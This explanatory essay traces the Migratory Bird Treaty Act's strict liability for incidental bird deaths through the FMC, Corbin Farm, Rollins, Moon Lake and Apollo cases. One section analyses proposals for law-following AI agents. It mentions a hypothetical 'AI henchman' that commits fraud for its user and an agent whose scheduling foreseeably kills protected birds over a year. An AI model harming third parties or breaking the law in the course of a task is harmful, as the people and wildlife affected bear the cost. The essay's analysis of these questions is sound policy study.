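# Unintended bird deaths under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and the side effects of AI agents

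## The Act, strict liability and harm as a byproduct

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 (MBTA) is a US federal law that makes it a crime to hunt, capture, kill, possess or sell a protected wild bird without government permission. It covers 1,093 species, most of the birds native to the country. Congress passed the Act when commercial hunting and the feather trade threatened many species. A person can commit the offence without meaning to, and without knowing that the bird was protected. Oil tanks, power lines and wind turbines also kill protected birds as a side effect, and since the 1970s American courts and administrations have disagreed about whether those deaths are crimes.

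The disagreement is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers or in the world with little step-by-step supervision. Some legal scholars propose that developers build these agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. But an agent may also do harm as a byproduct of lawful work, much as a refinery does. In the bird cases, judges decided how far a criminal statute applies to that kind of harm.

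### The treaty and the text

The United States and Great Britain, acting for Canada, signed a convention for the protection of migratory birds on 16 August 1916. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gives 7 December of that year as the date of ratification. Congress passed the Migratory Bird Treaty Act in July 1918 to implement the convention, and later amended it to cover treaties with Mexico, Japan and the Soviet Union. The Service, an agency of the Interior Department, enforces the Act. Tsang and Ward (2022) point out in *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act (MBTA)*, a legal survey for Congress, that the Act, unlike the Endangered Species Act, has no clause that lets any person sue to enforce it. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whom the government chooses to charge, and it charges few people. TRAC's *Taking, killing, or possessing migratory birds unlawful*, a page of federal court statistics,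 lists 17 prosecutions and 8 convictions for part of fiscal year 2026.

Section 703, the Act's main prohibition, makes it unlawful "by any means or in any manner, to pursue, hunt, take, capture, kill" a protected bird, except where regulations permit it. The section also covers possession, sale and transport. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* give the 1918 wording, in which "in any manner" came near the end of the list. In 1936 Congress moved the words about means and manner to the front and added "pursue". Readers who want the Act to cover industrial deaths rely on the phrase "by any means or in any manner". Their opponents answer that it concerns how someone takes a bird and does not settle what counts as taking.

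Congress never defined "take", the most disputed word in the Act. A Service regulation (50 CFR 10.12) defines it as to "pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect", or to attempt any of these. Most of these verbs describe things people do to animals on purpose. "Wound" and "kill" can also describe accidents, but "kill" was already in the statute, and the regulation leaves open whether it includes accidental killing.

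The Interior Secretary may permit what section 703 forbids, and the regulations provide for hunting seasons, falconry, taxidermy, scientific collecting and much else. In 2002 Congress exempted the armed forces' "incidental taking" of birds during military readiness activities. The exemption is weak evidence that Congress thought the Act otherwise covered such deaths. It would be pointless if the Act did not apply to them, but Congress was responding to a court ruling against Navy training near Guam, and a legislature may well override an inconvenient ruling without agreeing with it, let alone settling what an earlier Congress meant in 1918.

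An ordinary violation is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $15,000, up to six months in jail, or both. A separate felony applies to people who knowingly take birds and sell or barter them, or intend to. It carries up to two years in prison, but its maximum fine is $2,000, lower than the misdemeanor's.

### A hunter and a refinery

Suppose a hunter at the edge of a marsh shoots a duck of a species closed to hunting, mistaking it for one in season. A refinery beside the marsh has an open tank of oily water. That night another duck of the same species lands on the tank, perhaps mistaking it for a pond, and drowns. Nobody at the refinery wanted to harm the duck or knew it was there.

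A criminal conviction traditionally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The act, or *actus reus*, is here the taking or killing of a protected bird. The state of mind, or *mens rea*, may be intent, knowledge or recklessness. For a *strict liability* offence, the prosecutor must prove the act but not intent, knowledge or even carelessness. Federal courts treat the MBTA misdemeanor as a strict liability offence. In *United States v. Apollo Energies, Inc.* (2010), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kansas, Oklahoma and four other western states, counted at least seven other circuits that had held this or said so in passing.

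Under strict liability, the hunter is guilty. She aimed at a duck and killed it, which is a taking on any reading of the Act. Her only defence is that she honestly mistook the species, and that fails because the prosecutor does not have to prove her state of mind.

The refinery's case differs from the hunter's because its lawyers can accept strict liability and still deny that the company took a bird. A legislature can punish every taking, however innocent, without having decided what counts as a taking. On the *directed-at reading*, the Act covers only conduct aimed at birds, even if other conduct foreseeably kills them. The refinery, unlike the hunter, did not aim at a bird, so it did not take one. On the wider reading, to kill is to bring about a death, so a company that leaves a tank of oil open beside a marsh has killed any bird that dies in it. Lawyers call such a death *incidental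 take* because it results from an activity but is not the activity's purpose.

The offence can remain one of strict liability under the directed-at reading, even though asking what conduct was aimed at does seem to mean asking what someone was trying to do. The hunter meant to shoot the bird in front of her but did not know that it was protected. A court can require the intent to shoot without requiring that knowledge, and the offence is then still strict about the fact that makes her conduct criminal.

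Tsang and Ward divide the case law along similar lines. Courts generally agree that the Act covers direct and intentional killing, and they generally hold people who kill birds directly, such as hunters, strictly liable even without guilty knowledge. They disagree about indirect and unintentional deaths. By Tsang and Ward's count in early 2022, the Second and Tenth Circuits applied the Act to these deaths, while the Fifth, Eighth and Ninth limited it to purposeful action against birds. Because of this *circuit split*, the same federal statute applies differently in different regions. An open tank may be a crime in Oklahoma but lawful in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's 2015 ruling for the refiner CITGO controls. The Interior Department has reversed its view several times, most recently in 2025.

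Even the wider reading needs a limit, since windows and cars kill birds too. The Tenth Circuit limited it through *proximate cause*, the requirement that a harm be close enough to the defendant's conduct for the law to assign responsibility. The usual test is whether a person could reasonably have anticipated the harm as a natural consequence of the act. The court held that due process requires proximate cause before the government can convict anyone under the Act. It added that the defendant must be able to foresee the danger to birds, but that ignorance of the MBTA is no excuse. So a refinery manager who has already found a dead duck in a tank would struggle to argue that the next death was unforeseeable. This raises doubt about how strict the liability still is, because a test based on what defendants knew, or should have known, about birds dying in their equipment looks much like negligence,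 even though the court treats it as a question of causation.

### Why the law allows crimes without fault

For several centuries the common law required a guilty mind for a criminal conviction, and American judges still treat that as the norm. Exceptions developed as industry grew. In *United States v. Balint*, a 1922 narcotics case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a legislature may punish a careless seller of poison or diseased food who does not know what he is selling, "in order to stimulate proper care".

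The U.S. Supreme Court limited this idea in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, who collected scrap iron, had taken spent casings that belonged to the government. The Court noted that he loaded and crushed them in broad daylight and told the authorities at once that he had thought them abandoned. It held that the offence required criminal intent, although the statute did not say so for every form of the offence, because stealing is an old crime and Congress does not remove the need for intent from such a crime merely by failing to mention it.

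The Court treated regulatory offences differently. In a passage that the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable* quotes, it traced them to crowded cities and to the wide distribution of goods, which spread harm just as widely when producers fell short of reasonable standards. Drawing on *Morissette*, the Tenth Circuit reasoned that such offences are tolerable because the penalties are usually small and do no grave damage to a person's reputation, and because the accused can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect of someone in that position.

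In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof of a guilty mind (*mens rea*). To convict a man of possessing an unregistered machine gun, the government had to prove that he knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. The justices said strict liability was generally disfavoured in criminal law and looked for some express or implied sign that Congress had wanted it. They also reaffirmed that minor regulatory offences can do without *mens rea*. An earlier case had drawn the line by contrasting hand grenades and acid, whose handlers should expect regulation, with pencils and dental floss, for which a strict criminal rule might raise serious constitutional doubts.

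The bird misdemeanor fits this justification unevenly. The fine is small for a corporation, but six months in jail is serious for an individual. The hunter can wait to shoot until she is sure of the species, and the refinery can put a net over the tank. But a homeowner with a large window can't prevent every collision through ordinary care, and a pane of glass is an everyday object, closer to dental floss than to a grenade. The argument from preventability is strong for some incidental deaths and barely applies to others, which probably explains why courts that accept the wider reading look for limits such as proximate cause.

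Until 1986, neither the misdemeanor nor the felony provision of the Act required guilty knowledge. In 1985 the Sixth Circuit held that due process did not allow a penalty as heavy as the felony's without it, and the next year Congress inserted "knowingly" into the felony provision and left the misdemeanor as it was. The Senate committee's report stated that the change was not meant to alter strict liability for misdemeanors, which many federal decisions had upheld. This is very strong evidence that a hunter can commit the misdemeanor without guilty knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the Act covers a refinery that kills birds unintentionally, because the senators were discussing states of mind and not the meaning of "take". A defender of the wider reading of "take" can reply that the decisions by then included the conviction of a pesticide manufacturer, FMC, and that Congress left that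 result alone too.

### Agents built to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose giving AI agents a general disposition to obey the law. They have in mind agents that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. Such an agent might be willing to commit fraud for its user out of perfect loyalty, which would make it what they call an "AI henchman". A law-following agent would refuse. Current systems can read statutes and reason about them, so the proposal doesn't rely on hard-coding a short list of prohibitions. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

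Under the proposal, the agent need not obey every law, and the core of criminal and constitutional law matters more than niche rules. The agent might sometimes take an action that it thinks may be illegal. The case for the proposal is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

Much of the worry about applying human law to machines concerns *mens rea*, the mental element of a crime. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists intent among the human-centred concepts that do not carry over straightforwardly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that one could often omit the mental element and ask whether the agent committed the *actus reus* when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. The MBTA misdemeanor should then be an easy case, because it has no mental element to omit.

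A law-following agent, as they describe it, refrains from actions that it *believes* would violate a law it must follow. That works for fraud, where the agent can recognise the illegal act before committing it. The rule already fails for an agent in the hunter's place, because it would believe, as she sincerely did, that the shot was legal. Under strict liability that belief is irrelevant, but the agent's rule depends entirely on it.

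The refinery poses a harder problem because small risks add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent schedules maintenance for thirty open tanks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of drowning a protected bird on a given night. On any one night, the agent can truthfully judge that leaving a particular tank open will almost certainly kill nothing. Over a year, there are 10,950 tank-nights and about eleven expected deaths. If the nights are independent, the chance of no deaths is below one in 50,000. The agent can therefore be almost certain in January that it will have killed protected birds by December, even though it never takes an action that it believes will be a crime. Permission to run some legal risk covers a single night but does not settle how to treat the combined risk of many nights. The reasonable-person test has the same gap, since whether anyone "would have expected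 the harm" depends on whether the question is about a night or a year.

Instructing the agent to obey the Act to the letter, on its widest reading, is an unattractive fix. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) warns that automatic compliance can give force to rarely enforced rules that legislators never meant to apply so aggressively, and suggests that for many laws the right level of compliance is probably less than perfect. The Act is plausibly one of these laws, because it is a criminal statute that covers over a thousand species and yields only a handful of prosecutions a year. The workshop also discussed holding agents to a standard of reasonable care, which would at least require the scheduling agent to order nets. But reasonable care is no defence to a strict liability offence, and where the wider reading prevails, a careful agent whose nets fail in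 a way it could have foreseen has still helped to commit a crime.

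## The pesticide cases, 1977 to 1989

Federal prosecutors began to use the Act against industrial accidents in the early 1970s, when they charged oil companies whose open sludge pits had killed birds. *Shocked, Crushed and Poisoned* (Corcoran and Colbourn, 1999) lists several such cases from Colorado and Utah between 1973 and 1975. These cases did little to settle what the Act covered, because the companies pleaded guilty or no contest before anyone had to argue the question. It was argued in three later cases, all involving carbofuran, an insecticide that the FMC Corporation sold as Furadan. FMC killed birds while making it, and farmers in California and Idaho killed birds by spraying it.

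### The pond at Middleport

FMC ran a pesticide plant at Middleport, New York, and kept its wastewater in a ten-acre pond that attracted migrating waterfowl. Workers washed down the areas where they made carbofuran, a pesticide, and the wash water went into a sump, where chemical treatment was meant to break the carbofuran down before the water reached the pond. Then the plant began washing more often, to protect its workers, and the water left the sump before the carbofuran had time to decompose. The Second Circuit's appeal decision, *United States v. FMC Corporation* (1978), puts the concentration in the pond at about 75 parts per million, roughly 200 times the level that carried a significant risk of killing a bird.

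Five dead birds turned up around 11 April 1975, followed by 26 Canada geese and eight or nine ducks on 23 April. FMC did not know the cause, but it tried to keep birds away. It put styrofoam floats on the water, which may have acted as decoys. It fired loud cannons, which disturbed the neighbours at night, and then hired guards, some of whom slept on the job. The company did not learn until 29 May that carbofuran was the suspected cause, or until the end of June that the sump had failed. It did not have nets, alarms and alert guards in place until July, after the period the indictment covered.

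The government charged FMC with 36 counts. Judge John Curtin told the jury that good intentions and attempts to prevent the deaths were no defence. Since nobody disputed what had killed the birds, the appeals court thought this instruction was virtually an order to convict. But the jury acquitted FMC on half the counts. Curtin fined FMC $100 on each of the other 18, then let it off all but five, leaving $500. The appeals judges called this baffling, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's press release *Pesticide Plant Fined for Migratory Bird Violations* (1977) attributes it to the more than $4 million FMC had spent to fix the problem.

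The appeals court also wrote that FMC was convicted of killing 92 birds, while the press release gives 23. Agents found 92 dead birds and the indictment covered all of them, but the 18 counts on which the jury convicted covered only 23, so the opening sentence of the appeal opinion is imprecise. The dates support this. A later California decision describes the first two FMC counts as about 26 geese and 12 ducks, all dated 23 April, and the convictions cover only birds found between 25 April and 9 June. So the acquittals included the two large finds of 23 April, about 38 birds. Both figures are far below the total number of deaths, since the press release estimates that the pond killed thousands of birds that spring.

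### From a reservoir to a pesticide

FMC did not dispute that hunters are strictly liable, but it argued that even a strict liability offence requires some intended act, such as a hunter pulling a trigger. It said it had taken no such action against any bird.

The Second Circuit answered that the law can punish a person for failing to act when he has a duty to. The U.S. Supreme Court had recently held the president of a food chain liable on that basis, after rodents got at the food in a company warehouse. The Second Circuit also said that FMC had acted, by making a pesticide that it knew to be highly toxic. FMC had then failed to keep the poison out of the pond.

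Making pesticide is lawful, however, so the court still had to explain why doing so could make FMC responsible for killing birds. It turned to tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s, water from a landowner's new reservoir leaked through an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges held that someone who collects on his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. American courts extended the principle to blasting, crop dusting and other unusually dangerous activities, so that a business must pay for the damage these cause, however careful it was. The court reasoned that FMC had benefited from making carbofuran and should therefore answer for the harm.

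The analogy fits badly in two places. First, nothing escaped from FMC's land, because the birds flew in. The judges saw this but said the principle was the same, which seems fair, since a poisoned pond that attracts birds is about as dangerous to them as a poison that drifts out. The second problem is more serious, because *Rylands* is a rule about who bears a loss. Larry Corcoran, then a trial attorney at the Justice Department but writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (1999) that strict criminal liability does not shift the loss from the victim to the person who caused it. FMC's $500 fine compensated nobody. A fine can make the next manufacturer more careful, which is a good reason to punish a company that could have netted its pond. But that reason depends on the company having been able to prevent the deaths, and the tort rule applies even to someone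 who took every possible care.

The appeals judges could have argued that FMC should have foreseen the bird deaths. An earlier ruling in the same prosecution, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York's *United States v. FMC Corp* (1977), records that waste from the lagoon had killed fish downstream in October 1974. FMC signed a consent decree with the state about those discharges on 8 April 1975, a few days before the first dead birds turned up. The judges instead assumed in the company's favour that it had not known the water was lethal to birds, and relied on its knowledge that carbofuran was dangerous to people.

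The court also asked in a footnote, but did not answer, whether "kill" might appear in the Act only as the usual result of pursuing, hunting or capturing. If so, FMC would have been innocent. This question was an early form of the directed-at reading.

### Cars, aeroplanes and picture windows

If FMC killed birds by keeping a dangerous pond, a homeowner would seem to kill them by keeping a large window. Curtin had worried about this before the trial. He noted that jets, air pollution and tall buildings all kill birds, and asked whether the government could charge the people who put up the buildings.

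The Second Circuit conceded that applying the Act to deaths from cars, aeroplanes, glass office buildings or the picture windows of houses "would offend reason and common sense". But it said prosecutors and courts could deal with such situations at their discretion, and it quoted an older case on the use of small fines for innocent technical violations.

The court never decided whether the Act excludes windows that kill birds, or covers them and leaves prosecutors to decide whether to charge the homeowner. She has committed a crime only under the second reading, and she is then relying on the local prosecutor's good sense.

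The considerations that the court listed at the end of its opinion might still imply a rule. The court noted that the Act names no mental element, that the fines are minor, that Congress thought it important to protect migratory birds, and that FMC made a highly toxic chemical and failed to stop it from reaching the birds. The first three apply equally to the homeowner, so only the toxic chemical and the failure to contain it can separate the two cases. Together they suggest that people who handle unusually dangerous materials are liable for the birds those materials kill, and other people are not. This rule is usable, but it does not appear in the Act, whose phrase "by any means or in any manner" does not distinguish poison from glass. The rule also gives no clear answer for equipment that falls between the two, such as a power line.

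Corcoran argues that the facts do not support this distinction, because deaths from cars, aircraft and fixed objects are more foreseeable and avoidable than many of the deaths that courts have punished. He cites a 1979 government report that attributed 31.6 percent of about 197 million bird deaths caused by people, or roughly 62 million, to collisions with structures, and 1.8 percent, or roughly 3.5 million, to poison and pollution. On one night in January 1998, more than 5,000 birds died at lit radio towers on the Great Plains, and nobody prosecuted the operator.

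This reasoning works well against tower operators but less well against homeowners. Windows will almost certainly kill a great many birds this year, but the owner of one window may have no reason to expect that it will kill any. The judges who thought it absurd to prosecute a driver were probably likewise thinking of one driver hitting one bird, rather than drivers as a whole.

*Courts Hold Scienter Not Required for Conviction Under Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (Environmental Law Reporter, May 1978) interpreted the FMC and California decisions, taken broadly, as imposing strict criminal liability that only discretion in charging or sentencing would soften. That looks right for FMC. In *A Relic of the Past or the Future of Environmental Criminal Law*, Hamilton (2017) suggests that broad liability held in check by prosecutors may be the best model for diffuse environmental harms, but also wants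 courts to apply a consistent test of proximate cause. One argument for broad liability is that a legislature can't list in advance every device that will turn out to kill birds. However, it leaves people unable to tell from the statute whether they are criminals, and those whom prosecutors single out, such as a pilot in California, have little recourse.

### A sprayed field in California

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled in *United States v. Corbin Farm Service* in 1978, a month before the FMC appeal was decided. Patrick Feeney owned an alfalfa field less than three miles from the Sacramento National Wildlife Refuge. John Harris, who worked for the pesticide dealer Corbin Farm Service, advised him on what to buy, and Frank Michaud sprayed the field with Furadan from the air on 21 March. More than 1,000 American wigeon, a protected duck, allegedly died.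 The government charged all three men under the Act. It also charged them and Corbin Farm Service under the federal pesticide statute, which forbids using a product in a way inconsistent with its label.

The label said not to apply Furadan "on fields where water fowl are known to repeatedly feed". The defendants objected that this was too vague to support a criminal charge, since it didn't say how often "repeatedly" meant or who had to know. Judge MacBride replied that a vague phrase can still have clear cases. The phrase plainly covers a field where ducks feed morning and evening all year, but not one where they have fed once or twice in several years. Whether Feeney's field was close enough to the year-round example depended on evidence, so MacBride left that question for the trial. The government offered a witness who had seen many birds there on four of the preceding days, and crop damage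 that suggested three or four weeks of feeding.

The prosecutors argued that "known" meant known to anybody. MacBride thought this went too far, because a defendant who reasonably believed that ducks did not feed there should not be convicted because a stranger believed otherwise. But a defendant who deliberately avoided finding out could still be convicted.

Under the bird Act, the defendants argued that they had not meant to harm any birds, and the government admitted that it had no direct evidence that they had. MacBride held that the Act covers poisoning even when it is unintended. Congress was mainly concerned with hunting, but it banned killing birds "by any means or in any manner" and protected songbirds that few people hunt.

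Michaud then raised the case of a driver whose car hits a wigeon. MacBride gave a better answer than any in FMC. A driver can do little to save the bird, he replied, but someone about to spray a field may be able to see the risk to birds and avoid it. This gives a reason for the distinction instead of leaving it to prosecutors. But it is hard to reconcile with his later statement that the guilty act alone is enough for the crime. If the driver is innocent because he could do nothing, a careful sprayer should have an argument too. MacBride saw this, and wrote that defendants who had taken reasonable care, or were powerless to prevent the violation, would present "a very different question", which he did not decide.

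Michaud also argued that the government had arbitrarily prosecuted a few people while ignoring others who killed birds in similar ways. To win, he had to show that prosecutors generally left similar people alone and that they had chosen him for a forbidden reason such as race, religion or speech, and he showed neither. Courts will therefore hardly ever review the prosecutorial discretion that was supposed to make the Act tolerable.

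### One offence or a thousand

The government chose ten of the more than 1,000 dead wigeon and charged one count for each. The defendants argued that they had sprayed only once and so could have committed at most one offence.

MacBride agreed with them. The Act forbids killing "any" protected bird, so one death is enough for a crime, but that wording does not settle whether each additional death is a separate crime. The best evidence on that question came from 1960, when Congress created the felony for commercial killing. The Senate committee had complained that a hunter who took one bird over the limit faced the same penalties as someone who slaughtered wildfowl for a living. That complaint would have made little sense if each bird were a separate offence, because the commercial hunter would already have faced far heavier penalties. When Congress has not clearly defined the unit of an offence,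 courts resolve the doubt against turning one transaction into many crimes. MacBride dismissed nine of the ten counts, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed and adopted his reasoning in *United States v. Corbin Farm Service* (1978).

The maximum fine was then $500 per count, so each defendant faced up to $500 when the spraying was counted as one offense, but would have faced up to $500,000 if a thousand wigeon had been counted separately. At today's maximum of $15,000, those figures would be $15,000 and $15 million. The number of counts can also affect whether a defendant gets a jury. A single misdemeanor count under the Act carries no right to a jury, but FMC got one because Curtin added up the penalties on 36 counts.

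When harm is diffuse, counting offences by the act can produce more offences for fewer deaths. A pilot who kills a thousand ducks in one pass has committed one offence, while a pilot who kills one duck on each of ten flights has committed ten. Once a single death is likely, the maximum fine gives the first pilot no further reason to limit the number of deaths. Counting by the bird would fix this, but it would also lead to a ruinous sentence for a long run of small accidents.

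It is also unclear what counts as the act when no specific action kills the birds. MacBride had a single flight to count, but FMC's pond stayed poisonous for weeks, and prosecutors charged the company with roughly one count per species per day. FMC argued that a single course of conduct is a single offence, which Curtin apparently rejected from the bench, without a written opinion. For the thirty open oil tanks that together drown about eleven ducks a year, a court could count the single decision to go without nets, each of the eleven deaths, or each tank on each night it killed a bird. Corbin Farm provides no rule for choosing among these. Corcoran and Colbourn found that prosecutors had variously counted by bird, by day and by species, and considered the question still unsettled in 1999. Curtin had suggested using one unit for conviction and another for the sentence. This would let a court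 record every death without multiplying the fine by the number of deaths, and it is probably the most sensible suggestion in these cases for dealing with scattered harms.

### The farmer who had no warning

On 21 May 1988, Ronald Rollins sprayed about fifty acres of seed alfalfa with a mixture of Furadan and another registered pesticide. The alfalfa was on an island in the Snake River, between Oregon and Idaho. A flock of geese landed, ate the alfalfa and died. A magistrate convicted him, finding that a reasonable person would have known that alfalfa on that island would attract birds.

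The magistrate's other findings helped Rollins. He had used Furadan before without harming birds, and his neighbours had used it for years without a major incident. He applied the recommended quantity at the right time. He and a helper checked the field during the spraying and saw no geese feeding. Once the chemicals were applied, farmers had no effective way to keep geese off the fields.

In *United States v. Rollins* (1989), Judge Callister of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho accepted these findings and reversed the conviction. He agreed that the Act imposes strict liability, and said that, read this way, it could apply to a homeowner whose window killed a flock of geese or a pilot whose engines sucked them in. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. The Act does not mention pesticides, and an ordinary person would not expect it to be a crime to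 farm as everyone in the district had farmed for years. Callister therefore held the Act unconstitutionally vague as applied to Rollins. He answered the Second Circuit's suggestion about small fines by saying that "a violation of due process cannot be cured by light punishment".

That answer is correct, and it rules out the small fine, which was half of FMC's solution for a homeowner whose picture window kills birds. If she had no fair warning, she should not be convicted, even if the fine is only one dollar.

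The facts of the two cases can explain their different results. FMC had been finding dead birds for two weeks before the first death on which the jury convicted, and nets were available. Rollins had one accident, no earlier deaths to learn from, and nothing he could do once the geese arrived. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Rollins also brought a highly toxic chemical onto his land and failed to keep birds away from it, which is about all that the Second Circuit required. And FMC could have made Callister's textual point, since the Act mentions neither chemical ponds nor sprayed alfalfa.

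Corcoran thinks the Rollins case was really about foreseeability, and this is the more convincing reading. The meaning of "kill" was clear and nobody disputed that the geese had died, but Rollins had no reason to think that his spraying would kill them. Read this way, the case answers the question MacBride left open, since it implies that a careful person who could not have foreseen the death should not be convicted. The Tenth Circuit later made a similar idea into a general limit on the Act.

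The protection is narrow, though, because Callister ruled only on Rollins's circumstances. The defence also depended on a clean record, which the accident ended, so a farmer on the Snake River who sprayed the same mixture the following spring would have known that it had killed geese.

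## Power lines, oilfield equipment and the limits of foreseeability and notice

The Rollins ruling protected one farmer on the facts of his case. Two later cases, over power lines in Colorado and oil equipment in Kansas, turned the idea behind it into a general rule that a company can be guilty of killing birds it did not mean to kill, but only if it could have foreseen the deaths.

### The poles at Rangely

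Moon Lake Electric Association, a rural cooperative, supplied power to an oil field near Rangely, Colorado, through lines on 3,096 poles. The field is mostly treeless, so eagles, hawks and owls used the poles as perches. A large bird landing on or leaving a pole can touch bare contacts with its wingtips, complete the circuit and die at once. According to the Department of Justice's *Electric Utility Sentenced for Killing Eagles and Hawks* (1999), utilities can prevent this by insulating the contacts and fitting devices that keep birds from perching near them.

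In June 1998 federal prosecutors charged Moon Lake over the deaths of 12 golden eagles, four ferruginous hawks and a great horned owl. Six of the 13 counts were under the MBTA and seven were under a separate statute that protects eagles. Prosecutors alleged that Moon Lake had left inexpensive protective equipment off 2,450 of its poles, and that 38 birds of prey had died or been injured there in 29 months.

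Moon Lake asked the federal district court in Denver to dismiss the charges before trial. It argued that it had not meant to harm any bird, and that Congress had been concerned with the physical conduct of hunters and poachers, which running a power line does not resemble. Judge Babcock (1999), in *United States v. Moon Lake Electric Association Incorporated*, rejected both arguments. Intent was irrelevant under the MBTA, because the Tenth Circuit had already held that the misdemeanor was a strict liability offence. (The eagle statute does require knowledge or "wanton disregard", and he left that to a jury.)

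Babcock answered the argument about hunting by looking at the Act's verbs. He reasoned that only hunters hunt, shoot and trap, but that people kill and wound birds in many other ways, and that if "kill" covered only what hunters do, it would add nothing to the words around it. He also pointed out that nobody may sell a protected bird found dead of natural causes. That example supports him less than he suggested, because a ban on selling every carcass also stops poachers from claiming they found their birds dead.

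Most speakers in the congressional debates talked about hunters. Babcock cited two congressmen who had discussed boys breaking birds' eggs by accident, but one of them was mocking colleagues for imagining such a prosecution. Babcock reasonably concluded that the debates could support either reading, and he rested his decision on the text.

### Cars, windows and proximate cause

Moon Lake's last argument on the scope of the Act was that the government's reading would make drivers and homeowners criminals. In FMC, the Second Circuit had answered this concern by trusting prosecutors not to charge such people. Babcock found this inadequate because the meaning of a criminal law should not depend on "the good will of those who must enforce it".

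The judge relied on proximate cause instead. The government would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the deaths were foreseeable and that no independent cause had intervened between Moon Lake's equipment and the deaths. A bird's death is generally not a probable consequence of driving a car, flying an aeroplane, maintaining an office building or living in a house with a picture window, so these activities would not normally be crimes even when a bird dies.

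This improves on FMC because it makes the homeowner innocent, not merely unlikely to be charged. But the numbers don't support the distinction as well as Babcock supposed. By the prosecutors' figures, the unprotected poles at Rangely killed or injured about one bird a year for every 156 poles. *Raptor Electrocution Rates for a Utility in the Intermountain Western United States* (Lehman, Savidge and colleagues, 2010), based on a later survey of Moon Lake's lines, estimated between 0.0036 and 0.0112 deaths per pole per year, or one death a year for every 89 to 278 poles. Hamilton cites an estimate that vehicles kill between 89 million and 340 million birds a year in the United States. The country has about 280 million vehicles, so the average vehicle kills at least one bird every three years or so. Some of those birds belong to unprotected species, but an ordinary car is probably still far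 deadlier to protected birds than an ordinary pole.

A death is therefore not a "probable consequence" of maintaining any one pole, but it is nearly certain for someone who maintains thousands of them. Babcock assessed Moon Lake by its whole network but the driver by one car. A fairer comparison would have been a delivery company with 3,000 vans, which at the low estimate kills nearly a thousand birds a year and could easily know it. His test does not obviously excuse that company, or the owner of a glass tower whose staff sweep up dead warblers every morning in May. The words "generally" and "normally" allow for such cases, but he did not need to decide them.

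Moon Lake differs from the delivery company in that it had a cheap remedy. Babcock adopted a dictionary definition of proximate cause that refers to the foreseeable consequences of a "wrongful act", and a judge could use that phrase to build the remedy into the test. Running a power line is not wrongful in itself. If the wrong is leaving off inexpensive equipment that would save eagles, the test already contains a standard of care. If the wrong is simply killing the birds, the word "wrongful" adds nothing to the test. Babcock did not say which he meant.

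The decision came before any conviction, although Hamilton describes it as upholding one. Babcock had to accept the prosecutors' allegations as true when ruling on the motion, and no jury ever tested them because Moon Lake pleaded guilty in April 1999 to three counts under each statute. It paid $100,000, served three years' probation and had to retrofit its lines. A jury would probably have found the deaths foreseeable. Federal officials had told a Senate committee in 1972 that power lines were a constant source of eagle deaths in the West and that engineers had worked out the remedies. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Colorado Case Boosts Migratory Bird Protection* (1999) adds that Moon Lake had failed to respond when the Service asked it to correct the poles at Rangely.

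Lehman and colleagues found that the electrocution rate at Rangely was 47 percent lower in 2003–2004, after the retrofit, than in 1999, though they cautioned that they did not know how many raptors had used the field in 1999. The retrofit did not end the deaths, so a utility that has done what the court ordered can still expect to kill some eagles. Babcock's opinion does not settle whether those deaths are crimes too, a question that came up again in Kansas on a much smaller scale.

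### Birds in the heater-treaters

A heater-treater is a steel cylinder, up to 20 feet high, that separates oil from water as the mixture comes out of the ground. Its exhaust pipe is about nine inches across. Birds crawl into the pipe to nest, and some cannot get out.

In December 2005 a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service agent, acting on an anonymous tip, inspected more than a dozen heater-treaters belonging to Apollo Energies, a Kansas oil company. He found bird remains in about half of them. In February 2006 officers searched more widely in southeast Kansas, found over 300 dead birds, and identified ten as members of protected species.

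The Service did not seek prosecutions at that point. It wrote to 36 of the oil companies involved in the inspections, including Apollo, distributed a poster through equipment suppliers, and gave talks to the industry. A Kansas television station and the Associated Press ran stories. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Oil Field Equipment in Kansas Operated in Violation of Federal Migratory Bird* (2008) gives the deadline for modifying the equipment as 1 January 2007. In NBC News' *Dead birds found in oil drilling equipment*, the president of the state's independent oil and gas association estimated the cost of the modifications at $100 to $150 for each heater-treater.

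Agents returned in April 2007 and found a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, in one of Apollo's heater-treaters. They also found four protected birds in equipment belonging to Dale Walker, who did business as Red Cedar Oil. Walker reportedly said, "that's not good." The Service had not sent him its 2006 letter. He received his first letter in June 2007 and then put metal caps on his exhaust pipes. In April 2008 an agent searched again and found a protected bird stuck in the louvers, movable slats at the base of the heater-treater that give access to the heating equipment.

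A magistrate judge convicted Apollo on one count and Walker on two, one for each year. The judge fined Apollo $1,500, enough to retrofit ten to fifteen heater-treaters, and Walker $250 per count. The district court affirmed, and both appealed.

Judge Tymkovich, writing for the Tenth Circuit in *United States of America v. Apollo Energies, Inc* (2010), upheld Apollo's conviction because the company had known about the problem for nearly a year and a half and admitted leaving some pipes uncovered. He reversed Walker's first conviction. Walker's undisputed testimony was that he had not heard of birds dying in heater-treaters before April 2007. He didn't belong to the trade association that the Service had addressed, and he had missed the news stories. The magistrate had found that the problem was well known in the industry, but the appeals court found no substantial evidence of this from before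 the Service's campaign. A government witness had testified that the issue was "brand new" to the Service.

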